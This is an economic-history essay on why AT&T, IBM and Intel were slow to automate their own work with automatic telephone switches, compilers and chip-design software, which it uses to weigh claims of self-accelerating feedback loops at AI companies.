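Numbering was one of the less obvious problems. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only ten positions and no way to enter a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits, so a caller who wanted the Main exchange could dial M-A-I, which the switch received as 6-2-4. Without this or a similar scheme, the company would have had to renumber its customers in every large city and persuade them to remember much longer numbers. AT&T still had to print new directories and replace telephones that had no dials.

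Charging was harder still, because customers in large cities paid under many different plans and operators used marks on the switchboard to see which privileges each customer had. Buckley thought that full automatic service would require AT&T to review its whole system of charges, which regulators would then have to approve. Germany had the same difficulty. Its customers had a legal right to switch between several ways of paying, and the post office said it could not introduce automatic service in Berlin until the law changed.

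Converted exchanges also had to handle calls to and from manual ones for years, so engineers designed switchboards that could connect the two. Telephone companies rewired or replaced buildings, trained mechanics, and kept temporary operators on until the changeover. They used newspapers, radio, films and demonstrations to teach the public to dial. Some customers resented having to do the operators' work.

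The semi-automatic system is good evidence that these connections mattered at the time, and that economists did not simply find them in hindsight. It saved less labour than full automation but required no change to charges, telephones or customers' habits. Buckley reported this as one of its attractions in 1912, before AT&T decided to adopt dialling.

Feigenbaum and Gross also express the argument as a model. A firm carries out n activities, each with its own task, and one further task, such as switching, enters into all of them. The cost of activity i is

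g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·1(γ₀ = γᵢ).

Here γ₀ equals 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if people do it, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating both tasks saves α. The last term represents a further saving of β if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, each activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, because the mismatch costs more than the machine saves. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for automation n + 1 times instead of once, which is eleven times if it has ten activities. A firm in this position may do best to keep people doing everything for years, then automate all of it once the machines improve or its market grows.

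The model shows how AT&T's delay could have made business sense. But it assumes that mismatched methods are costly, and nobody has measured how much they cost AT&T.

### Why large cities came first

AT&T had by then worked out how to convert an exchange, so the remaining sixty years need a different explanation. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute them to the cost of serving large networks. A network with Q customers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers. A city with 50,000 telephones therefore has a hundred times as many customers as a town with 500, but about ten thousand times as many pairs (1.25 billion compared with 125,000).

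If operating costs are proportional to the number of possible connections, the saving from a machine also grows with the square of the number of customers. This is a strong assumption, because most pairs of customers never call each other. But manual calls did become harder to handle as cities grew, because operators had to reach more sockets, learn more exchange names and pass more calls to other exchanges. In 1930 W. M. Orbach of AT&T warned that if growth continued, the company would need most of the young women it could hire within a few years.

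Price seems to say the opposite, that automatic equipment favoured small companies because its cost per customer also rose as networks grew. Both accounts can be true if early switches had no advantage over operators in a large city but later ones did. Very small exchanges also had their own reason to automate, because a machine could provide service at night, when there were too few calls to justify paying an operator. The German post office told Buckley that automatic exchanges were cheaper than operators above about 3,500 lines, and also up to about 200 lines if they needed night service. Between those sizes, operators were cheaper, given the high prices the post office had paid for equipment.

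### What the data show

Feigenbaum and Gross searched newspapers published between 1917 and 1940 to find out when each city converted. Local papers usually announced the date because customers had to know when to start dialling. They and their assistants reviewed over 26,000 newspaper pages and added AT&T's list of large cities. They matched the dates to census records of individual workers from 1910 to 1940. The matched sample has 2,992 cities, of which 332 had begun converting by the 1940 census.

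City size was by far the best predictor of early conversion. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Based on the published coefficient, doubling a city's adult population raised its chance of having converted by about nine percentage points, though the figure in the paper's text is 12.5%.

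Feigenbaum and Gross estimated the effect on jobs in cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the telephone company usually converted every line in one night. They compared the change in employment in 261 cities that converted with the change in cities that had not yet converted, allowing for differences between states and between larger and smaller cities. The main estimates, restated as percentages instead of logarithms, are as follows.

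| Telephone workers | Change after conversion |
|---|---|
| Female operators | −36% |
| Female operators aged 16–25 | −41% |
| Female operators aged 26 and over | −28% |
| Female clerks | +11% |
| Male electrical engineers | +14% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

The paper describes the fall in the number of operators as nearly 50%, but its estimate, a drop of 0.443 in natural logarithms, corresponds to 36%. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. This gap is partly because operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. The older operators who stayed probably did more of this harder work.

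Feigenbaum and Gross interpret the growth in clerks, engineers and managers as a sign that conversion changed the whole organisation. That is reasonable, but a large machine would need engineers even if nothing else in the business depended on it. Their estimates also cover only the period after AT&T had decided to automate. They show what conversion involved and why small towns waited, but the explanation for the earlier delay comes mainly from company documents.

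### Other explanations

That earlier delay was partly because the technology was immature. Manual service was fast and accurate by 1905, and the first automatic systems were awkward to use and maintain. According to EBSCO, Bell had tried its own automatic equipment in many small towns and found it less reliable and more expensive than operators. AT&T concluded only in the late 1910s that machines could match operators in speed and accuracy.

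By 1912, Buckley had found that almost all telephone engineers accepted that automatic switches worked well, but they still disagreed about the cost. For Wellington, Buckley estimated about £40,000 for automatic equipment and £24,000 for a modern manual system, but expected the automatic one to save about £1,500 a year. Independent companies were running automatic exchanges in Chicago and Los Angeles, which weakens the claim that the equipment could not handle a big city. But these companies did not have to provide every service that AT&T offered in New York or connect hundreds of existing manual exchanges.

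When the Bell company in Los Angeles later combined its manual network with a former rival's automatic one, the work took 110 separate projects and about $1.25 million, according to telephonecollector.info's *The History of Los Angeles Telephone Service*. Some of the engineering that AT&T needed before it could automate therefore went into fitting new switches to an old network. Immature technology and interdependence overlap as causes, so it is hard to say how many years of delay each caused.

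AT&T was also attached to its existing manual system. Strowger offered the company his invention and received no reply. When Bell companies bought independents with automatic service, they at first removed the equipment and brought back operators. They stopped only after customers protested and some city authorities made keeping the dials a condition of the sale. A wish for one standard network could also explain the removals, but the company clearly misjudged its customers when it feared that people in large cities would dislike dialling. In Munich, at least 60% of customers disliked the automatic system when it arrived, but about two years later fewer than 2% still objected.

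Price gives most weight to wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War. AT&T issued its advice to convert large cities in 1917, before the post-war rise, though operators' pay was already increasing. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert earlier. Higher pay nationwide may still have helped persuade AT&T to start converting, without affecting which cities it chose first.

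Regulation is a less convincing explanation. Regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which gave the company a reason to buy more equipment and ask for higher prices. The lack of competition after about 1913 may have mattered more, but Feigenbaum and Gross have no comparable competitive network to test this against.

### AT&T as a maker

AT&T is an imperfect example of a maker, judged by what it sold when it first used the automatic switch. It sold telephone service, and the switch was invented by an outsider. Strowger was an undertaker and telephone customer who, according to a popular story, suspected the local operator of diverting his calls to a competitor. The company that grew out of his invention sold switches to telephone companies and had no large force of operators to replace. For the first twenty years, AT&T was in effect a potential customer for these switches, though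 it also owned an equipment factory.

That changed in 1910, when Western Electric had a working system of its own. AT&T began giving its customers dial telephones nine years later, in 1919, and converted the last of them in 1978. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia each opened an automatic exchange in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991, so AT&T started later than both and finished between them. These dates give no sign that making its own switches led AT&T to automate faster or slower.

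Conversion to automatic switching reduced the labour needed for each call, but people made so many more calls that the number of American operators still rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 by mid-century. By 1984 the number had fallen to 40,000. Across the industry, the number of employees per million calls fell by about 1.0% a year between 1902 and 1922 and 1.6% a year between 1922 and 1937, when automatic switching was spreading. The difference is modest, and the Depression makes the later figure hard to interpret.

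The next generation of switches spread somewhat faster. Automatic switching reached 75% of American telephones about thirty years after the Norfolk installation. Electronic switches, which Bell first installed permanently in 1965, took a little over twenty. Customers already had dials and numbers that worked with machines, so the second conversion disrupted much less of the business. But replacing operators had not given AT&T's engineers a better tool for designing switches, so AT&T lacked the feedback loop that people expect at AI companies.

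## Compilers and programming tools

Compilers come closer to a feedback loop than telephone switches do. A compiler is a program, so compiler writers can use a compiler to build one, and a few did so from the start. But IBM wrote the first widely used compiler in assembly language. The company kept writing most of its operating systems that way into the second half of the 1960s, long after its customers had switched to compiled languages.

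### What a compiler does

A processor carries out machine code, a series of numbers that each stand for one small operation, such as adding the contents of memory location 1352 to a running total. The first programmers wrote these numbers themselves. If they inserted a forgotten instruction, everything after it moved, and they had to correct every reference to anything that had moved.

Assembly language lets the programmer write short names such as ADD TOTAL. A program called an assembler looks up the numeric codes and assigns memory locations, but the programmer still writes roughly one line for each machine instruction. *Evolution of Compilers* (Jensen, 1966) describes compiling as an extension of this technique that allows more complex instructions. A compiler can turn one line into dozens of machine instructions, and the programmer need not know which ones.

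*A history of compilers* (Sestoft, 2014) gives a modern example in which two lines in the language C add up the square roots of a list of numbers. A simple translation has 15 machine instructions, which the processor repeats for every number in the list. If the compiler also optimises the program, looking for a faster way to get the same result, the translation has only six. Compilers therefore do two jobs that programmers used to do by hand, translating the program and making it fast. In the 1950s most programmers thought a machine might manage the first but not the second.

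### Why IBM built FORTRAN

John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed FORTRAN (short for "formula translating") in late 1953 for the company's next large scientific computer, the 704. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) says the cost of programming was a main motive. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent $100,000 on each and half the machine's time went on debugging, programming and debugging would cost $150,000 out of $200,000, or three-quarters of the total. Backus expected that share to rise as computers became cheaper.

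Programmers had reasons to doubt that a compiler would help. They saw their work as a creative art, and the existing systems for "automatic programming" made computers run five to ten times slower. Promoters had also called some of these systems almost human, though they were clumsy and full of exceptions. According to Backus, J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler built the first working compiler for algebraic formulas at MIT. It slowed programs down about tenfold.

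The 704's speed made the problem harder. Earlier computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with very large and very small numbers) and used slow subroutines instead. If a subroutine took 100 units of time and the compiled code around it wasted another 10, the waste hardly mattered. The 704 did such arithmetic about ten times faster, so the same waste would double the time from 10 units to 20. Backus believed that if FORTRAN programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, customers might reject the system.

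His group therefore spent most of its effort on optimisation. Scientific programs often work through tables of numbers, and the obvious way to find the entry in row I and column J is to multiply J by the length of a column and add I. Entries along a row are a fixed distance apart, so a good programmer moved from one to the next by adding a constant instead of multiplying. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller wrote a section of the compiler that worked out when this shortcut was safe. Other sections estimated how often each part of the program would run and used the estimates to decide what to keep in the 704's three index registers, which were small, fast stores for such positions. Backus writes that the results often surprised the people who had built the compiler.

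In late 1954 and early 1955, the group told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. It kept expecting to finish in six months until it released the system in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) puts the work at 18 person-years.

### The first users

Few customers showed much interest in the compiler before its release. Customers' representatives listened sceptically to Backus's talks and offered almost no suggestions. United Aircraft was an exception. After a talk there, the company agreed to let one of its programmers, Roy Nutt, work on the compiler two or three days a week while remaining its employee. In the summer of 1956 Nutt took the finished parts back to United Aircraft, which became one of the first customers to do real work with the compiler and used those parts until the full system arrived.

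IBM soon asked its representatives at installations of its 704 computer how much their customers used FORTRAN. Backus reported the answers to his superiors in *Present Status of FORTRAN* (1957), a memorandum dated 1 September, less than five months after the release. Of the 35 installations that had replied, nine lacked the magnetic drums that FORTRAN required, and three had special problems that it was not intended for. Of the other 23, 70% used FORTRAN for at least a fifth of their programs and 35% used it for at least half. Customers estimated that programming now took between a tenth and a half of the time and money it had taken before.

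The memorandum also lists the heaviest users. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote 75% of its new programs in FORTRAN. General Electric's project for nuclear-powered aircraft and United Aircraft each wrote 66%. Boeing, the engine maker Curtiss-Wright, the weapons laboratory at Livermore and the Council for Economic and Industrial Research each wrote 50%. These organisations had many formulas to calculate and paid their own programmers. IBM had built FORTRAN for that kind of work, and would profit mainly by selling computers to the organisations that did it.

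The survey covered customers, so it can't show how much IBM's own programmers used FORTRAN. It also counted programs rather than machine time, which exaggerated the compiler's share of the computing. The programs that customers still wrote by hand were often a few very large ones, such as simulations of nuclear reactors, that took up most of the machine's time.

Use still grew quickly. In April 1958, more than half of 26 installations used FORTRAN for over half of their problems. By that autumn, according to Backus, it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s then in use. Like a count of the lines of code that AI writes, that last figure measures the amount of code produced, not how much of the programmers' work was automated. In one example from Backus and colleagues, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements and the compiler turned them into about 1,000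 instructions. If half of a centre's instructions came from programs like that one, its programmers would have written about 21 lines by hand for every line of FORTRAN.

In the same example, the programmer took a one-day course, then wrote the program in four hours, and estimated that it might have taken three days by hand. That is about six times faster, assuming eight-hour days, though the compiler's developers chose the example and warned that one case is seldom a good measure. They had hoped to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of their former level. At the time, preparing a problem accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving it. If all of that preparation had shrunk to a fifth, the total cost would have fallen to 47% of what it had been, most of it the unchanged cost of running the finished programs.

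Debugging remained a bigger problem than the FORTRAN group expected. In a 1954 report, the group had predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so the first version did little to check for mistakes. Backus later called the prediction hopelessly optimistic.

Software technologies usually spread more slowly than FORTRAN did. Pfleeger (1998) found that an idea takes 17 years on average to become ready for general use, with a range of 11 to 23. FORTRAN went from a proposal to generating more than half of the 704's instructions in under five years. The comparison depends on the starting date, though. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) traces the idea of a high-level language (one whose statements describe a calculation without spelling out machine instructions) to the German engineer Konrad Zuse, who completed a design in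 1945. His full manuscript stayed unpublished until 1972. Counting from 1945, the idea took 13 years to reach FORTRAN's level of use.

### IBM's own programs

FORTRAN's developers wrote the first compiler in assembly language, because a compiler written in FORTRAN would itself have needed some other means of translation. They also wrote the next version, FORTRAN II, in the IBM 704's assembly language, and McJones's *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II* reproduces its complete source code.

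FORTRAN was also poorly suited to writing compilers, which mostly handle text and tables of symbols, because IBM had designed it for formulas. In FORTRAN III, Ziller added ways to handle text and let programmers mix assembly language with FORTRAN. IBM never distributed this version generally, but about 20 installations, most of them IBM's own, received it in the winter of 1958–59. This is the clearest sign that IBM used FORTRAN for its own work in these years, and it came more than two years after United Aircraft had put the first version to work.

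Operating systems were a larger part of a computer maker's programming. An operating system loads other programs, divides the memory among them and controls equipment such as printers and tape drives. It runs whenever anyone uses the computer, so any inefficiency slows every user. According to a history on the website of the Multicians, who built the Multics operating system, developers in the early 1960s wrote almost all operating systems in assembly language because they thought compiled code was too slow.

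MIT's programmers followed this practice with one exception when they wrote CTSS, a time-sharing system that let many people use one computer at once. They wrote the scheduler, which decides whose program runs next, in a compiled language because they wanted to keep experimenting with it safely, and ease of change mattered more to them there than speed.

Computer makers and laboratories gave up assembly language at different times.

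| Operating system | Who wrote it | When | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTSS | MIT | Early 1960s | Assembly |
| Master Control Program for the B5500 | Burroughs | Mid-1960s | A dialect of ALGOL |
| OS/360 | IBM | Mid-1960s | Assembly |
| Multics | MIT, General Electric and Bell Laboratories | From 1964 | PL/I |
| Unix, first version | Bell Laboratories | 1969 | Assembly |
| Unix, rewritten | Bell Laboratories | 1973 | C |

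Burroughs, a smaller rival of IBM, could adopt a higher-level language early because it had designed its computers to run programs written in ALGOL, a language for describing calculations. The hardware kept intermediate results in a stack, where the last item added is the first removed, and compilers could easily produce efficient code for it. IBM had to make OS/360 run on a family of computers, including small models with little memory. Its system programmers began using their own higher-level language, PL/S, only towards the end of the decade.

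The Multics group chose a high-level language, PL/I, before it had a good compiler. *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (Corbató, 1969) describes the experience under the heading "five years with a temporary compiler". Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research organisation, took part in the project from 1965 until 1969 (Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, *Multics*). Some of its researchers then wrote Unix. Although they had just spent years with PL/I, they went back to assembly language for the first version. Four years later they rewrote it in C, which one of them had developed for the purpose.

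The C version of Unix came 16 years after FORTRAN's release. That gap overstates how slowly systems programmers adopted compilers, because writing an operating system in the FORTRAN of 1957 wasn't practical. They needed languages that could handle text and control the machine directly, and had to develop some of these themselves. IBM had built the FORTRAN compiler for calculating formulas, but most of its own programming was systems work. Customers with formulas to calculate switched within about 18 months, while IBM, despite the advantages of being the maker, did most of its systems programming by hand for another decade.

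### Compilers that compile themselves

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can translate its own source code (the version people write and read). The idea is older than FORTRAN. In 1951 Corrado Böhm, a student in Zurich, described such a compiler for a computer that nobody had built.

NELIAC was an early self-hosting compiler in practical use. The US Naval Electronics Laboratory in San Diego developed it in 1958 for simulations. Huskey, who helped design it, writes in *Machine Independence in Compiling* (1962) that its translator "has always been written" in NELIAC itself. Programmers could therefore revise the compiler easily, and its source code served as up-to-date documentation. NELIAC counts as user innovation if we classify a tool by what the organisation sold when it first used it, because the laboratory used NELIAC for its own simulations and did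 not sell compilers.

The first version of a self-hosting compiler needs something else to translate it. Programmers can do this by hand, or write a small version in another language. Once one version works, it can help produce the others. *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* describes how the laboratory moved its compiler from a Univac computer to one made by Control Data Corporation (CDC).

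1. The laboratory already had a compiler that ran on the Univac and produced Univac machine code.
2. Programmers changed the part of its source code that chose the machine instructions, so that it would produce CDC code. They translated the changed source with the old compiler. The result still ran on the Univac, but its output was for the CDC machine.
3. They gave this second compiler its own source code to translate. The result was a third compiler, which both ran on the CDC machine and produced code for it.

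The method also let programmers produce versions for several IBM and Datatron computers, though not automatically. Huskey estimates that each new computer could take up to six person-months of work, because somebody had to rewrite the part that chose instructions. One of the Datatrons worked in decimal instead of binary, so programmers had to do part of the conversion by hand.

The programming language Lisp offered another way to begin because it already had an interpreter, a program that runs other programs without first translating them into machine code. In the early 1960s, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin of MIT wrote a compiler entirely in Lisp. They ran the compiler in the interpreter with its own source code as input, and it produced a machine-code version of itself. Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* quotes their estimate that compiled programs would run about 40 times as fast as interpreted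 ones, partly because the interpreter was inefficient.

Klim Maling had written a Lisp compiler in Lisp before Hart and Levin did, according to Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler*. Robert Brayton was writing one in assembly language at the same time, and the group apparently dropped Maling's because an assembly-language compiler would "obviously" be faster. Like operating system developers, they doubted the speed of high-level languages, even though they were developing one themselves. The choice of assembly language made the compiler hard for Brayton's colleagues to maintain after he left MIT.

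*Portable LISP Compiler* (Griss and Hearn, 1980) reports that most Lisp compilers were by then written in Lisp. The rest of a Lisp system took longer to move to Lisp. *Lisp-in-Lisp* (Brooks, Gabriel and Steele) reports that until the early 1980s every version of Lisp still had either a fairly large core in assembly language or extensive microcode, an even lower level of instructions inside the processor. That was about twenty years after Hart and Levin's compiler first translated itself.

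Self-hosting was far from universal. FORTRAN, which mattered more commercially than NELIAC or Lisp, was not self-hosting in its early versions. *The Multics PL/1 Compiler* describes the Multics compiler as the only PL/I compiler in existence written in PL/I, although IBM had defined the language and sold its own compiler for it.

### What a compiler gains by recompiling itself

A self-hosting compiler seems to be a perfect feedback loop, and people often cite it in arguments about self-improving AI. Suppose an old compiler takes 60 minutes to compile the source code of a new one. The new compiler does the same amount of work as the old one, but the programs it produces run 20% faster.

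The old compiler first translates the new compiler's source code. The resulting copy of the new compiler works, but it still takes 60 minutes to translate a program of that size because the old compiler chose its machine instructions. The programmers then use this copy to translate the same source code again. The second copy has the better instructions and runs 20% faster, so it takes only 50 minutes.

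If they repeat the process, the second copy produces a third in 50 minutes. The third is identical to the second, because the same rules applied to the same source code give the same result, so it and every later copy will also need 50 minutes. (Programmers compare the second and third copies as a check, because a difference probably means there is a mistake in the compiler.) Recompiling made the compiler faster at applying its rules, but did not improve the rules. For another gain, somebody has to think of a new optimisation and add it to the source code.

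Even the single gain may not appear, because better optimisation usually takes more computing. If the new compiler has to do 30% more work on each program, the recompiled version needs 65 minutes and is slower than the old one. FORTRAN II had a similar problem. Backus writes that for many users its most obvious defect was its long compiling times, as they waited for it to optimise programs they were still debugging and would soon change. He repeatedly suggested a second, faster compiler without optimisation, but the group then in charge tried to combine fast compiling and good code in one compiler. The resulting FORTRAN IV compiler was slower than later fast compilers and produced worse code than FORTRAN II.

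A faster compiler shortens its developers' waits, which can help them find the next improvement. But if they spend a tenth of their working time waiting for it, making it 20% faster saves less than 2% of their time. They gain far more when they stop writing in assembly language, but they can make that change only once.

In the late 1990s Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, made a deliberately rough estimate of how much compiler optimisation had sped up programs. He assumed that switching on a good compiler's optimisations made typical programs about four times as fast, and that researchers had been working on the subject for about 36 years. On those assumptions, optimisation had doubled program speed every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year.

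Proebsting's calculation leaves out the labour that compilers saved, and some programs gain much more than others. But it provides no evidence of a feedback loop that speeds up progress. Improvement was also uneven, and Backus says other compilers did not match FORTRAN I's handling of tables and loops until the middle and late 1960s. FORTRAN I's output was already close to good handwritten code on a simple machine, which left little room for improvement.

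Writing a new compiler became much easier. FORTRAN I had taken 18 person-years, but in 1960 Donald Knuth, aged 22, wrote an ALGOL compiler for a Burroughs computer between June and September. Better tools were probably only a small part of the reason. By then, researchers had worked out simpler methods for translating formulas, which anyone could use, and most early compilers attempted far less optimisation than FORTRAN.

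### The tools that stayed on the shelf

Programmers did not take up every tool meant to automate their work. In the 1980s software companies began selling packages for computer-aided software engineering (CASE). A programmer or analyst drew diagrams of an organisation's data and procedures, and the tools checked the diagrams for consistency and produced some or all of the program from them. The most ambitious packages covered every stage from planning to testing.

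*How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) reports a study which found that, one year after introduction, 70% of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used, though not to capacity. Another survey found that only 24% of 63 leading organisations used CASE at all. Many managers had bought the tools when qualified developers were scarce and demand for software was growing, so they had good reason to want them to work.

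Kemerer's explanation is that managers expect an immediate gain from a new tool, but the first projects that use it usually go worse than projects without it. Forecasts of how long this period would last ranged from six months to more than two years. One trade publication advised companies to plan for half the normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and then a gain of 30 to 50%. On those figures, a team loses three months' worth of work in the first six months, and a manager who judged the tool after a year would see only that loss. The team would make up the lost work 18 to 22 months after it started.

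Programmers had to learn much less to use FORTRAN than to use CASE tools. In an example from Backus and colleagues, a programmer took a one-day course and saved time on the first program. Teams adopting CASE tools often had to learn a new method of planning software as well as the tool itself, much as AT&T had to change its numbering and charges before it could use automatic switches.

In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999), Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer compared when organisations acquired a technology with when they put it to use. The gap was very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools and more moderate for relational databases and fourth-generation languages, which let programmers describe what they want in fewer lines than earlier languages. An adoption lag measured from purchases would therefore be too short, especially for CASE.

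These studies cover companies that bought CASE tools, so they don't show whether the companies that sold the tools used them to write their own software. But they do weaken the idea that programmers will automate programming whenever they are offered the tools to do it. Programmers quickly adopted compilers, which had a large and immediate benefit, but dropped CASE tools, whose benefit was uncertain and more than a year away.

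### The number of programmers

The tools that succeeded could have put programmers out of work. If a compiler cuts the labour per program to a fifth, employment grows only if people want more than five times as many programs. Given the savings that FORTRAN's customers reported, demand had to grow two- to tenfold to keep the number of programmers constant.

The number of programmers grew by much more than that. The 1970 US census counted roughly 160,000 computer programmers. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers at about 1.9 million. The categories differ, but by far too little to explain a more than tenfold increase. In 1992, 35 years after FORTRAN's release, Kemerer still described a shortage of qualified developers.

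Compilers contributed to this growth by making programs cheaper, but cheaper computers probably contributed more. In 1958 about 60 organisations had a 704. Once a computer cost less than a car, millions of businesses could use software that had not been worth the cost of a machine before, which created more work for programmers.

The official counts also exclude people who program as part of another job. One of Backus's aims was to let engineers and scientists write their own programs for the 704 instead of explaining each problem to a specialist. When an engineer at Boeing did so, a programmer lost a task, but the total amount of programming people did could still rise.

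## Software that designs chips

Better chip design software helps engineers build a faster computer, whereas a better compiler gets more out of an existing one. Engineers run the software on today's computers to design the chips for the next ones, which can then run more demanding software. IBM was using its computers to help design computers in the late 1950s, and by the late 1980s Intel's engineers wanted to design each new processor on machines that contained the previous one. Yet Intel's processor generations stayed three or four years apart throughout.

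### From a description to a chip

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the metal wires that connect them. A few transistors make a logic gate, which performs one simple operation, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Designing a chip involves four kinds of work.

1. Engineers describe what the chip must do. They usually write a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies how values move between the chip's registers, or small stores, at each tick of its clock. For a counter, the rule might be that the stored number goes up by one at each tick unless a reset signal is on.
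2. They turn the description into a network of gates. When software does this, engineers call it logic synthesis.
3. They choose a place on the silicon for each gate and a route for each wire. The factory uses the finished layout to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit.
4. They check the design, which they call verification. The description has to do what they intended, the gates have to match the description, and every signal has to arrive before the next tick.

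Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that does or checks any part of chip design. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, a history by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and other engineers who took part, describes how EDA spread at Intel from the bottom up, starting with layout, then circuits, then logic. At each level, Intel usually automated checking well before design, because the engineers dealt with the most laborious task first. They still write a processor's register-transfer level (RTL) description themselves.

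IBM automated most of these steps before Intel did.

| Step | IBM | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and checking layouts by computer | By 1966 | 1970s |
| Relying on simulation to check the logic | By 1982 | 386 (1985) |
| Logic synthesis | 1982 | 386 (1985) |
| Proving that the gates match the description | 1982 | Pentium (1993) |

The Intel dates are when the processors went on sale, so its engineers were using the software somewhat earlier.

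### IBM

Computer History Museum's *1966* traces electronic design automation to the late 1950s, when IBM began using computers for the clerical work of documenting the design of its 700 series. That series included the 704, for which IBM built FORTRAN. By 1966 James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were entering circuit designs on graphical displays, and their software checked the designs for errors and converted them into mask patterns. Koford then moved to the chipmaker Fairchild and helped develop similar tools there, so IBM lost its lead through departing staff, as Brown and Sharpe had.

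IBM sold computers at the time, so it was using its own product. The design software was user innovation, because IBM wrote it to help make computers and did not at first sell it.

Logic synthesis took much longer. Engineers had known systematic ways to simplify logic since 1953, but IBM's early programs converted every circuit to a two-level form. This form amounts to a list of the input combinations that should produce a 1, and the list can grow exponentially. A circuit that tests whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on needs a list of 524,288 combinations, though a chain of 19 simple gates can do the same job.

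*EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) describes a different approach that an IBM team started on in 1979. The team realised that because human designers' logic wasn't optimal, synthesised logic only had to meet the same requirements for speed, size and ease of testing. Their program made many small local improvements, replacing one group of gates with a cheaper group that did the same thing. IBM began using it for production chips in 1982, more than twenty years after it had started documenting designs by computer.

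IBM's 3081 mainframe was the company's first product to rely on simulation for checking the logic, and engineers found 84% of the logic problems before they had any hardware. By 2000 the standard was above 96%. Simulation worked partly because a strict design rule required all signals to settle before the next clock tick. The simulator could then calculate only the final values at each tick, which made it 10 to 100 times faster.

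IBM's commercial computers were still too slow to simulate its designs. A System/370 mainframe could simulate a multiprocessor computer at half a clock cycle per second. IBM therefore built a special machine, the Engineering Verification Engine, which simulated between 250 and 1,000 cycles per second. Its product designers shared nine of these machines at the peak. An ordinary customer could not easily have built one, so this is good evidence that a maker can adapt its tools to its own work. But IBM later let another company, Quickturn, sell two of the machine's successors, which made them available to IBM's competitors.

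Darringer and colleagues were IBM engineers writing about IBM's achievements. They call the tools a significant competitive advantage but give no figures for the design time or labour saved.

### How Intel automated its design work

Intel's first business was memory chips. In the 1970s its draftsmen stored layouts on computers, but its engineers designed most circuits with pencil and paper. The company did not yet make a processor powerful enough for serious design work.

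Intel's first attempt at logic simulation failed. In the mid-1970s the company developed a simulator called LOCIS, and the designers of the 8086 processor converted their drawings into the simulator's standard gates. But they had saved space with unusual arrangements of transistors that the standard gates did not match, and LOCIS produced an overwhelming number of irrelevant timing warnings. The designers went back to writing models of their chips in general-purpose programming languages. One of the first, in 1978, was a FORTRAN program that simulated the 8087, an arithmetic chip.

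For the 286, engineers wrote the RTL description and then translated it into gates and transistors by hand. The 386 had about twice as many transistors, and Intel's managers wanted software to do more of the translation. They went to the University of California, Berkeley, where Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Robert Brayton, Richard Newton and their students were developing design tools and giving them away.

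| Processor | Year | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | 1982 | 134,000 |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million |

Intel's circuit simulator was already a version of Berkeley's SPICE. For the 386 it also took Espresso, which simplified logic, and TimberWolf, which placed gates. TimberWolf used simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts with a rough arrangement and repeatedly tries a small change, such as swapping two gates. It keeps any change that shortens the wires. If a change makes the wires longer by an amount d, the program keeps it with probability

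P = e^(−d/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the program runs. At a temperature of 20, the program accepts a change that adds 10 units of wire 61% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it accepts the same change less than 1% of the time. Accepting bad changes early on lets the program escape from arrangements that no single swap can improve.

This took a lot of computing, and Intel's engineers ran it on an IBM 3081, the mainframe whose design IBM had checked by simulation. Computer makers could use their own machines for design, but they also sold those machines to other chip designers.

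TimberWolf and the synthesis tools worked on standard cells, which are ready-made gates of uniform height that software can arrange in rows. Many designers objected because they were used to adjusting every transistor, and a fixed set of cells took away some of that freedom. When Intel tried to create one cell library for the whole company, each project group wanted its own special cells. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that getting the groups to agree was one of the most difficult and political jobs in the company. Resistance weakened partly because the 386 used CMOS, a newer type of circuit in which clever adjustment of individual transistors helped less.

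The 486 was a bigger test because it had more than four times as many transistors as the 386 and its designers could reuse less of the previous processor. Without new tools, Intel would have needed far more than the roughly 100 people who eventually worked on it, and managers doubted they could find, train or afford so many. Gene Hill, who ran processor development, gave up 15 engineering posts from his own budget so the design software group could hire people. An Intel engineer spent two years at Berkeley and sent each new version of the university's logic synthesis program to Intel's software team in Israel.

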